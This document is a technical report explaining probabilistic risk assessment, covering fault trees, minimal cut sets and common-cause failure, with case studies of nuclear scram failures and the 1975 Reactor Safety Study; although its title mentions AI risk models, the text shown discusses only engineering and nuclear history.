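# Dominant cut sets that historical probabilistic risk assessments missed, and what they imply for AI risk models

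## Fault trees, minimal cut sets and four ways to miss one

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured way of estimating what can go wrong in a system, how likely it is and what it would cause. Nuclear regulators and space agencies use it for disasters too rare for past cases to show how likely they are, and some researchers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence. Several systems assessed this way have failed through combinations of events that the analysts had left out or thought negligible. This report examines what went wrong in those analyses and how far anyone can trust a similar analysis of an AI catastrophe, which has no precedent.

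The usual definition of risk comes from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 split it into three questions. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives them as what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Written as mathematics, risk is a set of triplets:

R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c

Each S is a scenario, L its likelihood and X its consequences. The small c stands for "complete". The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that the set must include all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. An analyst can compare a likelihood with data but has no comparable test for a scenario that nobody wrote down. Engineers call the resulting doubt completeness uncertainty.

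### Trees and gates

Bell Laboratories created fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). To build one, the analyst starts from the disaster, called the top event, and works backwards. The analyst asks what would be immediately sufficient to cause it, then asks the same about each of those causes, stopping at basic events, which need no further breakdown or for which failure data exist. A basic event might be a valve that sticks, a technician who forgets to reopen a line, or a fire. Two kinds of gate join the levels. An OR gate produces its output if any one input occurs, while an AND gate requires every input to occur.

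In 1963 Bell illustrated the idea with a household water heater. A device measures the temperature of the water and signals a controller, which shuts the gas valve. If the flame stays on regardless, a relief valve lets the pressure out. The top event, F, is the rupture of the tank. For that to happen the relief valve must fail to lift (A), and the gas must keep burning, either because the temperature device fails to actuate the controller (B), or because the controller fails to actuate the gas valve (C), or because the gas valve fails to close (D). With AND written as multiplication and OR as addition,

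F = A(B + C + D) = AB + AC + AD

Each product on the right is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The combination ABC would also burst the tank, but it is not minimal because AB is enough without C. The four events can happen or not happen in 16 combinations. Seven of these burst the tank, and each of the seven contains at least one of the three minimal cut sets. The number of events in a minimal cut set is its order. All three here are of order two, so no single failure on this tree is enough to burst the tank.

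A real tank can also rust through and split at normal pressure. Bell's drawing was a simplified illustration and has no event for that.

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, a disturbance that starts an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power. It branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails, until every branch reaches an end state. To find the frequency of a branch, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each system works or fails as it does on that branch, given everything that has already happened. Suppose that a fire starts in a building once in 100 years, that the sprinklers fail in one fire out of 50, and that the fire doors fail one time in ten when the sprinklers have failed. An uncontrolled fire then occurs on average once in 50,000 years.

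Fault trees usually supply the failure probabilities at the branches of an event tree. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), mentions tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees for the Space Shuttle, which shows how large a PRA can be. *The Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full PRA of civilian reactors.

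### The sum and its largest term

To find the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities inside each minimal cut set and then adds the products:

P(top event) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

Engineers call this the rare-event approximation. It double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, so the sum is slightly too high. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, the manual on which the NASA one builds, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) put the error at about 10 per cent or less as long as the total stays below 0.1. Multiplying the event probabilities within each cut set can cause a more serious error, because it is valid only if the events are independent.

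Each extra event in a cut set multiplies its probability by another small number, so the terms of the sum differ greatly in size. With components that fail about once in 1,000 times, a cut set of order one has a probability near 10⁻³, one of order two near 10⁻⁶ and one of order three near 10⁻⁹. A few terms, the dominant cut sets, usually make up almost the whole sum. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events that had more than 64 million cut sets. Software therefore drops any cut set whose probability falls below some threshold, such as 10⁻¹². This is harmless when the probabilities are right, but if the analyst has multiplied the probabilities of events that share a cause as if they were independent, the program may drop a combination that matters.

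The NASA handbook gives an example in which one failure accounts for most of the sum. A pump fills a pressure tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch then opens, which makes a relay cut the power to the pump, and a timer does the same if the switch sticks. The tank bursts if the switch and the timer both fail, which has a probability of one in 100 million. Two other pairs of failures have similar probabilities. But the relay alone can burst the tank if its contacts stay closed, which has a probability of three in 100,000, and the tank itself can fail, with a probability of five in a million. On these assumed figures, the relay contributes 86 per cent of the total, the tank 14 per cent and the three pairs together less than 0.1 per cent.

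Stamatelatos and colleagues report that students who draw this tree most often jump from the ruptured tank straight to the pressure switch and miss the relay. Even with correct arithmetic, such a student would get an estimate of about five in a million, a seventh of the right figure.

### Two pumps

Suppose a plant needs at least one of two pumps to start on demand, and each pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in a million.

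Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause the two pumps share, such as a faulty batch of seals or a technician who leaves both pumps' valves shut after a test. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the beta factor. The shared cause stops both pumps on one in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 1/1,000). Separate failures of the two pumps add only 0.81 in a million (0.0009 squared), so the total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the first answer. A third pump of the same make would cut the separate failures to below one in a billion, but if the shared cause stops all three, the total would barely change.

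The tenth is a round number for illustration, and a smaller fraction would still matter. In an example by Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components back each other up, each fails once in 1,000 times, and only 1 per cent of the failures are shared. Counting the shared failures raises the probability that all three fail from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The common causes they say have occurred include installers putting check valves in backwards, which nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves after installation.

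Finally, suppose that both pumps draw from a single tank, that on one demand in 1,000 someone has left the tank's outlet valve closed, and that the analyst omitted this valve from the tree.

| Cut set | Order | Failures per million demands | Share of the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail separately | 2 | 0.81 | under 0.1% |
| A shared cause stops both pumps | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| The outlet valve is closed (omitted) | 1 | 1,000 | 91% |

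The plant fails about 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, about 1,100 times the original estimate. An engineer who trusted the tree would buy better pumps, but halving the pumps' failure rate would lower the plant's true failure probability by less than 5 per cent.

### Four kinds of miss

After an accident, investigators can compare the combination of events that caused it with those in the assessment. The analysts or their employers may have mishandled that cut set in any of four ways, and the evidence differs for each.

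A cut set is omitted when it appears nowhere in the analysis, like the outlet valve. A reader can confirm the omission by checking the assessment's list of initiating events, its cut sets and its statement of scope. Some omissions are deliberate, because every analyst has to set a model boundary, the limit of what the assessment includes. Vesely and colleagues stress that the choice of outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, assessed only events arising inside the plant, according to the National Academies. It calculated a core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year, of about one in a million.

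Analysts also leave out some human errors on purpose. They generally model errors of omission, in which nobody takes a required action, but not errors of commission, in which someone makes matters worse by taking a wrong action, such as switching off a working safety system. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this is because it is hard to limit the range of wrong actions a person might take or to put a probability on them. Analysts leave out other failures inadvertently. The same handbook notes that they have often omitted failures under conditions a component was not designed for, because they tacitly assumed that design conditions would hold.

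An underrated cut set is one that the analysis includes but gives too low a probability. One failure proves little about this, so investigators need a failure rate. If the pumps at the plant above had failed to start 12 times in 1,000 demands, the assumed rate of one in 1,000 would be untenable, because at that rate 12 or more failures would occur by chance less than once in a billion sets of 1,000 demands. Accidents are seldom frequent enough for such a test, so precursors are more useful. These are real events that completed part of an accident sequence without the accident following.

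To show that analysts wrongly treated events as independent, investigators need both a calculation that multiplies the separate probabilities and a failure report that traces the failures to one cause. The report is necessary because two pumps can break down on the same night for unrelated reasons. Vesely and colleagues give a checklist of what components may have in common, including manufacturer, location, maintenance, operators, and susceptibility to flood or earthquake. Floods are awkward to classify because one that disables both pumps is both a common cause and an external event, meaning an initiating event from outside the plant's own systems. A workable rule is to count the cut set as omitted if the scope of the analysis excluded floods, and as wrongly independent if floods were in scope and the analyst still multiplied the separate probabilities.

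The remaining possibility is that the analysts found the cut set and nobody acted on it. The evidence for this is mostly outside the assessment, in dated memoranda, budgets and minutes. It must show that people with the power to change the plant knew of the danger before the accident and did not act. A line in a printout of thousands of cut sets is weak evidence that they knew, unless the analysts ranked the cut set high or someone singled it out. A miss of this kind counts against the organisation and does not damage the method's reputation, and may even improve it.

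### What one accident can prove

Let f be the accident frequency that an assessment gives per reactor-year, and T the number of reactor-years that the plants have run in total. The expected number of accidents is fT. If accidents arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none is exp(−fT), and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−fT)

The chance of at least one accident in T reactor-years is 1 − exp(−fT), where f is the accident frequency per reactor-year. When fT is small, this is close to fT. A single accident can discredit a very low estimate of f but seldom a moderate one. A hundred reactors running for 30 years make 3,000 reactor-years. If f is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26 per cent, so an accident would be no reason to reject the estimate. It would also be consistent with a frequency of three in 10,000, or even three in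 100,000, which gives a chance of about 9 per cent. If the assessment had claimed one in a million, the chance would be 0.3 per cent, and an accident would be reason to doubt the estimate even before allowing for a flaw in the argument behind it.

An accident-free record is also weak evidence. Even if the true frequency were one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, reactors would run for 3,000 reactor-years without an accident about 5 per cent of the time. Wellock describes how US regulatory staff faced this problem when they informally set a limit of one in ten million for any single accident scenario, which would have taken generations to check against experience.

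How an accident happened can be better evidence of missing cut sets than the fact that it happened. Each cut set causes accidents in proportion to its probability. In the two-pump plant, about nine failures in ten would come through the outlet valve that the analyst left out. If the omitted cut sets made up only 1 per cent of the true probability of failure, the first accident would come through one of them one time in 100. A first accident through an omitted cut set is therefore a fair sign, though not proof, that omitted cut sets account for a large part of the risk.

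This reasoning applies to a plant that someone picked before knowing its fate. People pick Three Mile Island, Challenger and Fukushima because they failed, and investigators looked for what the analysts had missed because there was a disaster to explain. Stamatelatos and colleagues maintain that PRA has repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that had escaped some of the best safety experts. They are advocates of the method, but their claim points to a real gap in the evidence, because when an owner repairs such a weakness, there is no accident for a commission to investigate.

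Famous failures can show that a kind of miss occurs and how it happens, but not how often. If analysts found the dominant cut sets at 95 of 100 plants and the owners dealt with them, most accidents would happen at the other five. Nearly every accident report would then describe a miss, even though the analysts missed something at only 5% of plants. Estimating the rate would require a sample chosen without regard to outcome, such as every reactor assessment from a given decade, compared with all the reactor-years that followed.

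## Early reactor estimates and the failure to shut down, 1953–1983

Engineers tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster before they had fault trees. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made plutonium for weapons in reactors at Hanford in Washington state. The AEC's safety advisers considered these its least safe reactors. According to Wellock, they noted in 1950 that showing the chance of a disaster was one in a million would dispel their concerns.

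In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, which General Electric ran for the government, proposed a way to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. The method treated a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so analysts could estimate the probability of each link and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not obtain realistic probabilities. Bartel gives three reasons: the staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, their failure records did not suit the statistical method, and the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. Better records and some training could have solved the last two problems. Imagining every path was harder, because a path that nobody has thought of enters the records only after it has caused a failure.

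In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated, in a report known as WASH-740, that the worst accident at a civilian reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked experts how likely such an accident was and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year, although some experts refused to give a number. When Congress asked for an update in 1964, the estimated consequences were worse because reactors had grown larger, and the AEC looked to probabilities to put them in context.

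Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, worked from the short operating record and could say only that major accidents would happen at most once in every 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two major accidents a year. Another estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the safety systems, gave between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The contractor's upper limit is 20 trillion times the lowest figure in that range. Wellock treats the second estimate as a separate exercise, whereas Bartel attributes its figures to the contractor.

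Part of the gap arises because the figures are of different kinds. The 500-year figure is an upper limit, and a short record cannot support a much lower one. The record does not constrain an estimate built up from parts, which analysts can lower by multiplying in more probabilities. The AEC's staff judged the low figures useless, since even 10⁻⁸ a year meant that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. According to Bartel, the AEC attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. The AEC did not publish the update.

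### A routine fault and a failed scram

Several times a year, an ordinary event such as a pump trip, a steam valve closing or a loss of outside power upsets a power reactor. Engineers expect these events and call them anticipated transients. The usual protection is a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that stop the chain reaction. If the rods stay out, the event becomes an "anticipated transient without scram". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, and its staff explained the danger in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978). When a transient cuts the reactor off from its normal cooling, the pressure can rise enough to threaten the reactor vessel, its pipes and the valves of the standby cooling systems. Unless power and pressure fall within a few minutes, the core can lose its water and melt.

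The frequency of such events is a product:

failures to scram per reactor-year = transients per reactor-year × probability that a scram fails on demand

In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's reactor safety advisers, warned that the industry's plan for preventing meltdowns placed the whole burden of protecting the public on the shutdown system. Experts had recently realised that a molten core in a large reactor might break through the containment building, and the industry had responded by promising emergency cooling so reliable that no core would melt. Epler estimated that scrams failed about once in 1,000 demands. Each plant had a transient about once a year, so 1,000 reactors would have about one failure to scram every year. *Contribution of Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) to Core Melt*, a 1989 University of Michigan study by Giachetti, reports his claim more cautiously,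 as a prediction that boiling water reactors could not be expected to do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. In both versions the reason is common-cause failure, in which an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, for example, could disable every redundant part of the system at once.

General Electric, which sold boiling water reactors, gave a figure of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Wellock describes this as the odds of a transient followed by a failed scram. However, the consultant he quotes compared it with the AEC staff's 10⁻³ for "the unreliability of reactor scram systems", and Giachetti gives the company's claim as 10⁻¹⁵ per demand. The company's and the AEC staff's figures are therefore most probably both estimates of how often the scram system fails when called upon, and they differ by a factor of about 400 billion. If General Electric meant the yearly odds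 of a transient followed by a failed scram, the gap would change by a factor of ten at most, because transients occur one to ten times a year. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who later helped to launch *The Reactor Safety Study*, called the company's estimate "nonsense".

Extremely small failure probabilities almost always come from multiplying larger ones. Five independent failures, each with a probability of one in 1,000, would have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵. The NRC's staff wrote in 1978 that earlier analyses had reached such small probabilities by assuming that failures were independent.

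### The relays at Kahl

A counterexample had already occurred, in equipment that General Electric supplied. In 1963 staff at the Kahl reactor in West Germany replaced all the relays in the scram system, tested the new ones and restarted the reactor. About two weeks later a routine test showed that all the new relays had failed.

The NRC staff traced the cause to the factory, which had recently moved. Workers at the new site had not heated a protective coating long enough to cure it. An electric coil held each relay's contacts closed while the reactor ran, and cutting the power was supposed to release them and start a scram. Engineers considered this fail-safe because a power failure would also shut the reactor down. But the warmth of the coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts together. The test before the restart could not reveal the fault because the relays had not yet been warm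 for long enough. Technicians later found the same fault in some relays at Monticello in Minnesota, before that reactor started up.

By 1978 the staff had counted only one complete scram failure, at Kahl, in nearly 700 reactor-years at commercial plants. If a scram system fails undetected once in 700 years and operators test it every month, each failure lasts half a month on average, so the chance that the system is broken when a transient occurs is about one in 17,000 (700 × 24). The staff raised this estimate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about one in 9,000, to allow for having only one failure in the record.

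The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, argued that Kahl should not count because the manufacturer had corrected the fault. The staff replied that if a system has ten ways to fail, each with a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years, one of them will probably appear within 1,000 reactor-years, and correcting it lowers the total frequency by only a tenth. This argument is good for a highly reliable system but weaker for one with a single dominant fault. Kahl also mattered less than the dispute suggests, because excluding it would have lowered the staff's estimate only to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. EPRI's much lower estimate depended more on some 75,000 successful scrams that it attributed to naval reactors. The staff, who had reviewed the classified naval record, thought EPRI had misread it.

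The table compares the main estimates. The NRC counted fewer than 75 power reactors in the United States in 1978, and the average reactor scrammed about eight times in 1980, so American plants had at most about 600 scrams a year. The last column uses that total.

| Source of estimate | Probability that a scram fails | One failure expected in |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric, about 1970 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 700 billion years |
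| EPRI, from 1976 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 560 years |
| AEC staff, 1973 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 24 years |
| NRC staff, 1978 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 years |
| AEC staff figure quoted in 1970 | 10⁻³ | under 2 years |

Operating experience could not settle the matter quickly. The staff calculated that reactors would have to run for 58,000 reactor-years without a failure to show a failure probability of one in a million with even 50 per cent confidence. The staff gave little weight to fault trees on this question because the trees either left out common-cause failures or included them by arbitrary methods.

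### Eleven years without a rule

Giachetti found that the regulators reached essentially the same position in 1970, 1972 and 1975. They wanted plants either to survive a failed scram or to have a much better scram system. In 1973 they briefly asked for two independent scram systems at new plants. Reactor vendors and utilities resisted, especially changes to existing plants. In February 1971 General Electric proposed backing up the scram at one planned reactor with an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core. A month later it argued that two existing reactors did not need the trip. Many operators of boiling water reactors installed it only after the NRC issued a formal order in February 1980.

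The utilities also cited *The Reactor Safety Study* to argue that failures to scram contributed little to the risk. Giachetti recalculated the contribution from the study's own figures. Failures to scram accounted for about 10 per cent of the core-melt probability at Surry, a pressurised water reactor in Virginia, but 40 per cent at Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania, where they were a dominant contributor.

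In 1978 the NRC staff estimated about 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures to scram per reactor-year, 200 times their safety objective of one in a million. In a later volume of the same report, they decided that a numerical objective was not yet a satisfactory basis for regulation. Hanauer (1979) wrote in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?* that a resolution had seemed assured several times.

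### Browns Ferry 3, June 1980

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama were shutting the reactor down to repair its feedwater system. They pressed the scram buttons at about 30 per cent power, but 76 of the 185 control rods did not insert fully. All 76 were on the east side of the core, according to the NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980). A second attempt left 59 rods partly out and a third left 47. The fourth, nearly 15 minutes after the first, fully inserted all the rods.

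In a boiling water reactor, high-pressure water drives each control rod by pushing on one side of a piston, while water on the other side escapes into a large pipe called the scram discharge volume. If that pipe is already full, the pressures equalize and the rod stops. Each rod had its own piston, but half the rods emptied into the same discharge volume. *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the usual explanation: one discharge volume was already partly full, the first scram filled it, and it drained a little between attempts, which let more rods move. Nobody found the blockage that would have kept it from draining, so this remains an inference, but it fits the fact that only one side was affected and that repeated attempts made partial progress.

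The design included several level sensors that were meant to start a scram before too much water collected, but according to this explanation they failed to do so. Two years earlier, the NRC's staff had reported that no failure of rods or drives had come close to a scram failure, and reactor vendors had defended the drive mechanisms after examining them part by part. But at Browns Ferry the problem was in the drain that the mechanisms shared. The NRC had already issued a bulletin on degraded scram discharge volumes on 12 June, 16 days before the event.

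Lochbaum states in *Fission Stories #107* that *The Reactor Safety Study* estimated the probability of a blocked discharge volume interfering with a shutdown at less than one in 10 million. If so, its analysts had considered the cut set but underestimated its probability.

### Salem 1, February 1983

Salem 1, a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor in New Jersey, used electromagnets to hold its control rods above the core. The current for the electromagnets passed through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would drop the rods. On 22 February 1983, during a startup, an automatic scram signal failed to open either breaker, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand. The review afterwards concentrated on why they had done so, and nobody noticed that the automatic scram had failed.

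After the reactor restarted, low water in a steam generator triggered another automatic scram on 25 February, at 12 per cent power, and again neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. This time investigators traced the failure to the undervoltage trip attachment, a device on each breaker that turns the electrical signal into mechanical movement. The NRC's analysis attributes all four breaker failures to a binding latch in this device. Staff had maintained both breakers badly, and Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, describes lubricating oil that had in effect turned to glue. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, according to UCS's *Fission Stories #106*.

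If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, both would have failed together once in a million demands. Salem had two double failures in four days. The second adds little evidence about their frequency because the cause of the first had not been corrected, but it shows that a common cause can persist when nobody knows about it.

In the table below, the top event is that the rods do not go in when first called for. The middle column gives the combination of failures needed to cause it, assuming that failures are independent.

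| Reactor | Assumed cut set | Actual cut set |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl, 1963 | Each relay sticks for its own reason (one event per relay) | A badly cured coating on the whole set (order 1) |
| Browns Ferry 3, 1980 | Dozens of rod drives fail separately | Water in a shared discharge volume, and no scram from its level sensors (order 2) |
| Salem 1, 1983 | Breaker A sticks and breaker B sticks (order 2) | The same bad maintenance of both breakers (order 1) |

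Core damage would also have required other conditions, such as high power and operators who did not respond in time. Still, scrams had failed at two American plants within three years, and of the estimates above, only 10⁻³ makes that unsurprising. The comparison is rough, because Browns Ferry was a partial failure and the three-year period was chosen with hindsight to include both failures. Even so, these problems are too small to make an estimate of one in 400 trillion plausible.

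The vendors wrongly treated dependent failures as independent. By the early 1970s the regulators had a better estimate and a list of remedies, so their failure was closer to finding a cut set and not acting on it.

### The rule of 1984

The NRC published its final rule on 26 June 1984, 15 years after Epler's warning. Giachetti lists the main requirements. Reactors made by General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering needed a diverse scram system, which uses different equipment from the main one. Boiling water reactors needed the automatic pump trip, and pressurised water reactors needed equipment to trip the turbine and start the auxiliary feedwater automatically. A separate NRC proposal covered a diverse scram system for Westinghouse reactors, the type at Salem.

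Diverse equipment protects against a bad batch of relays, but less well against poor maintenance. W. Kerr made a similar point at an NRC advisory meeting when he asked how a diverse scram system would address a failure that the agency's own task force had blamed on poor maintenance and poor management.

In 2003 the NRC concluded that the rule had reduced the risk at reasonable cost. Lochbaum wrote in 2015 that the same measures would have been "great" ten years earlier, but by 2018 he thought they had made little difference. In bulletins after Browns Ferry and Salem, the NRC had already made owners deal with the shared causes. Scrams had also fallen from about eight per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1992, as plants corrected the faults that triggered them. If dangerous transients fell in proportion, this alone would have cut the frequency of failures to scram by a factor of four, even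 if the scram system became no more reliable.

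## The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers, 1972–1979

In August 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered a new study of reactor accidents. It conceded that a complete analysis of rare accidents was probably beyond current knowledge, and asked the analysts to report their uncertainties. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it from day to day. Some 60 people took part over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), in October 1975. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400.

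### Joining event trees to fault trees

Rasmussen's team studied Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, the largest pressurised and boiling water reactors about to start operating. The team first planned to rely mainly on fault trees. These gave failure probabilities for single systems but described poorly how one system's failure affects the others, so the team added event trees as a step before the fault trees.

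The first appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), traces event trees to the decision trees that mathematicians had developed for business problems. It also explains that in ordinary licensing, analysts specified enough backup equipment for a safety system and then did not consider its total failure further. Rasmussen's team considered the possible failure of every system and assigned each failure a probability.

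Event trees exposed many dependencies before the analysts multiplied any probabilities. For example, a tree might start with a broken pipe and branch on whether four things work: electric power, emergency core cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air, and the containment building. If each failed independently once in 100 times, all four would fail in one pipe break out of 100 million. But the cooling pumps need electricity, and a molten core would eventually breach the containment. The analysts therefore deleted the later branches wherever the power had failed, because the other systems would fail too. With those branches deleted, all four would fail in one pipe break out of 100.

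The analysts made each remaining branch the top event of a fault tree, under conditions set by the event tree. Surry, for example, has three accumulators, tanks that empty water into the reactor after a pipe breaks. This part of the emergency cooling fails if two of them fail. If the break drains one accumulator, only one more has to fail, so the analysts drew a separate tree for that case. A typical fault tree had about 300 basic events, which could combine in some 30,000 ways to disable the system.

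### Failure data and human error

American reactors had run for too few years to supply most of the failure rates, so the team took them largely from other industries, including coal and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants, and checked them against reports of incidents at nuclear plants in 1972 and 1973. It raised the rates for equipment that would have to work in radiation or hot steam.

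For most of the failure rates, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The analysts carried this uncertainty through the trees with a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer picks a random value for every failure rate from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. The spread reflects uncertainty about the failure rates but not about whether the trees are complete.

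Data on human error were sparse, and the team admitted that its figures were partly subjective. It assumed that an operator working without supervision would fail to open a manual valve about once in 100 times. The valve itself would stick closed about once in 10,000 times and rupture about once in a million. The team used higher error rates for actions that operators would have to take quickly during an accident. It also counted time out of service. A pump taken apart for one hour a week is unavailable about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is about 60 times the chance that the valve sticks.

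These additions greatly changed the results. In Surry's low-pressure injection system, human error made up 60 per cent of the probability of failure, testing and maintenance 23 per cent and faulty equipment only 16 per cent. Most safety systems had estimated failure probabilities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Rasmussen's team contrasted this with earlier fault trees that gave 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, and noted that its own figures agreed with experience where measurements existed.

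### A value between two bounds

Some common causes, such as a manufacturing defect in every relay of one make, do not appear as events in any tree. To test whether they could matter, the team first assumed that all the components of one kind in a system would fail together and recalculated the system's failure probability. If the probability hardly changed, the team did not analyze those causes further.

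Where dependence did matter and nobody had data on it, they took a value between two extremes. Suppose that two systems fail with probabilities P(A) and P(B). If they are independent, both fail with probability P(A) × P(B), which is the lower bound. If they are completely dependent, both fail as often as the more reliable one fails alone, which is the upper bound. The estimate is the geometric mean:

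P(both fail) ≈ √(lower bound × upper bound)

For earthquakes, the Reactor Safety Study assumed that the strongest earthquake a plant had to withstand would damage any one safety system with a probability of one in 1,000. The probability of two systems both failing would then be between 10⁻⁶, if the failures were independent, and 10⁻³, if they were fully dependent. The study used the geometric mean of these bounds, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, with an uncertainty factor of 30 in each direction, which covers nearly the whole range.

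The same formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the two pumps in the first section, compared with 10⁻⁴ if they share a tenth of their failures. That error is tolerable, and much smaller than the error from assuming independence. However, the formula uses no information about shared causes, and it overstates the benefit of extra equipment. Adding a third pump reduces the lower bound to 10⁻⁹ and leaves the upper bound at 10⁻³, so the estimate drops to 10⁻⁶. For n identical components that each fail with probability p, the estimate is p^((n+1)/2), so each extra pump cuts it by a factor of about 30, even if one shared cause would stop them all.

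### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

*Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood et al., 1977), a report for the utilities' research body EPRI, gives the draft study's estimate of core melt as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 17,000. The final figure was 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, the rounded average of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for Surry and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Peach Bottom. The study team thought the true value would almost certainly not exceed 3 × 10⁻⁴, about one in 3,300.

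| Plant | Sequence leading to core melt | Estimate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | Leak through a hole of ½ to 2 inches, then emergency cooling fails | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Surry | Leak through a hole of 2 to 6 inches, then emergency cooling fails | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Surry | Outside power lost, backup feedwater fails, power not restored in about an hour | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Surry | Two check valves fail and reactor water bursts a low-pressure system | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
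| Surry | Hole larger than 6 inches, then emergency cooling fails | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Peach Bottom | Transient, then all removal of leftover heat fails | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Peach Bottom | Transient, then the scram fails | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rows for Surry add up to only about two thirds of its total. Part of the difference comes from smaller sequences, and part from the Monte Carlo calculation, because the median of a sum of very uncertain quantities tends to be higher than the sum of their medians.

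Small leaks were the largest contributor at Surry. The team expected a hole of half an inch to two inches about once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency pumps would then have to inject water, and operators would later have to switch the system to recirculate it. The estimates imply that injection fails about nine times in 1,000 and recirculation about six times in 1,000. Most of the risk in the recirculation step came from operators setting the valves wrongly.

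The estimate for loss of power is a short multiplication. A plant loses its outside supply about once in five years (0.2 a year), and its normal cooling stops. The backup feedwater system then fails about 1.5 times in 10,000, and in one case out of five the supply does not return within about an hour:

0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶

In about half of these cases, power would return soon enough to run the equipment that protects the containment. In the other half, with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, the plant would have no alternating current from any source and the containment would probably burst. One reason the backup feedwater performed poorly was that Surry's two reactors shared an emergency diesel generator, which could serve only one of them if both lost outside power.

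The check valves matter little if the top event is core melt but a great deal if it is a large release of radioactive material. Two valves in series separated the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from pipes designed for 600. If both failed, the pipes would almost certainly burst outside the containment and let radioactive material escape directly. This sequence dominated the largest releases at Surry, although it contributed only about 7 per cent of core melts. Operators could not tell from the control room whether one of the valves had already failed. The team calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut the danger by a factor of about 20. The team had used the method to find a dominant cut set of order two, and a cheap remedy, before any accident had happened.

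### What the team had not expected

The total was 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that experts had often quoted for core melt. Rasmussen's team attributed the difference to small leaks and transients. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which turned out to contribute about a tenth as much as the dominant accidents. The team also concluded that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, because the molten fuel would usually sink into the ground with most of its radioactive material. This reasoning fit Surry better than Peach Bottom, whose smaller containment would probably burst from overpressure.

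The team called it "somewhat surprising" that its reviewers could not confirm, in some areas, that the two plants' detailed designs met their earthquake requirements.

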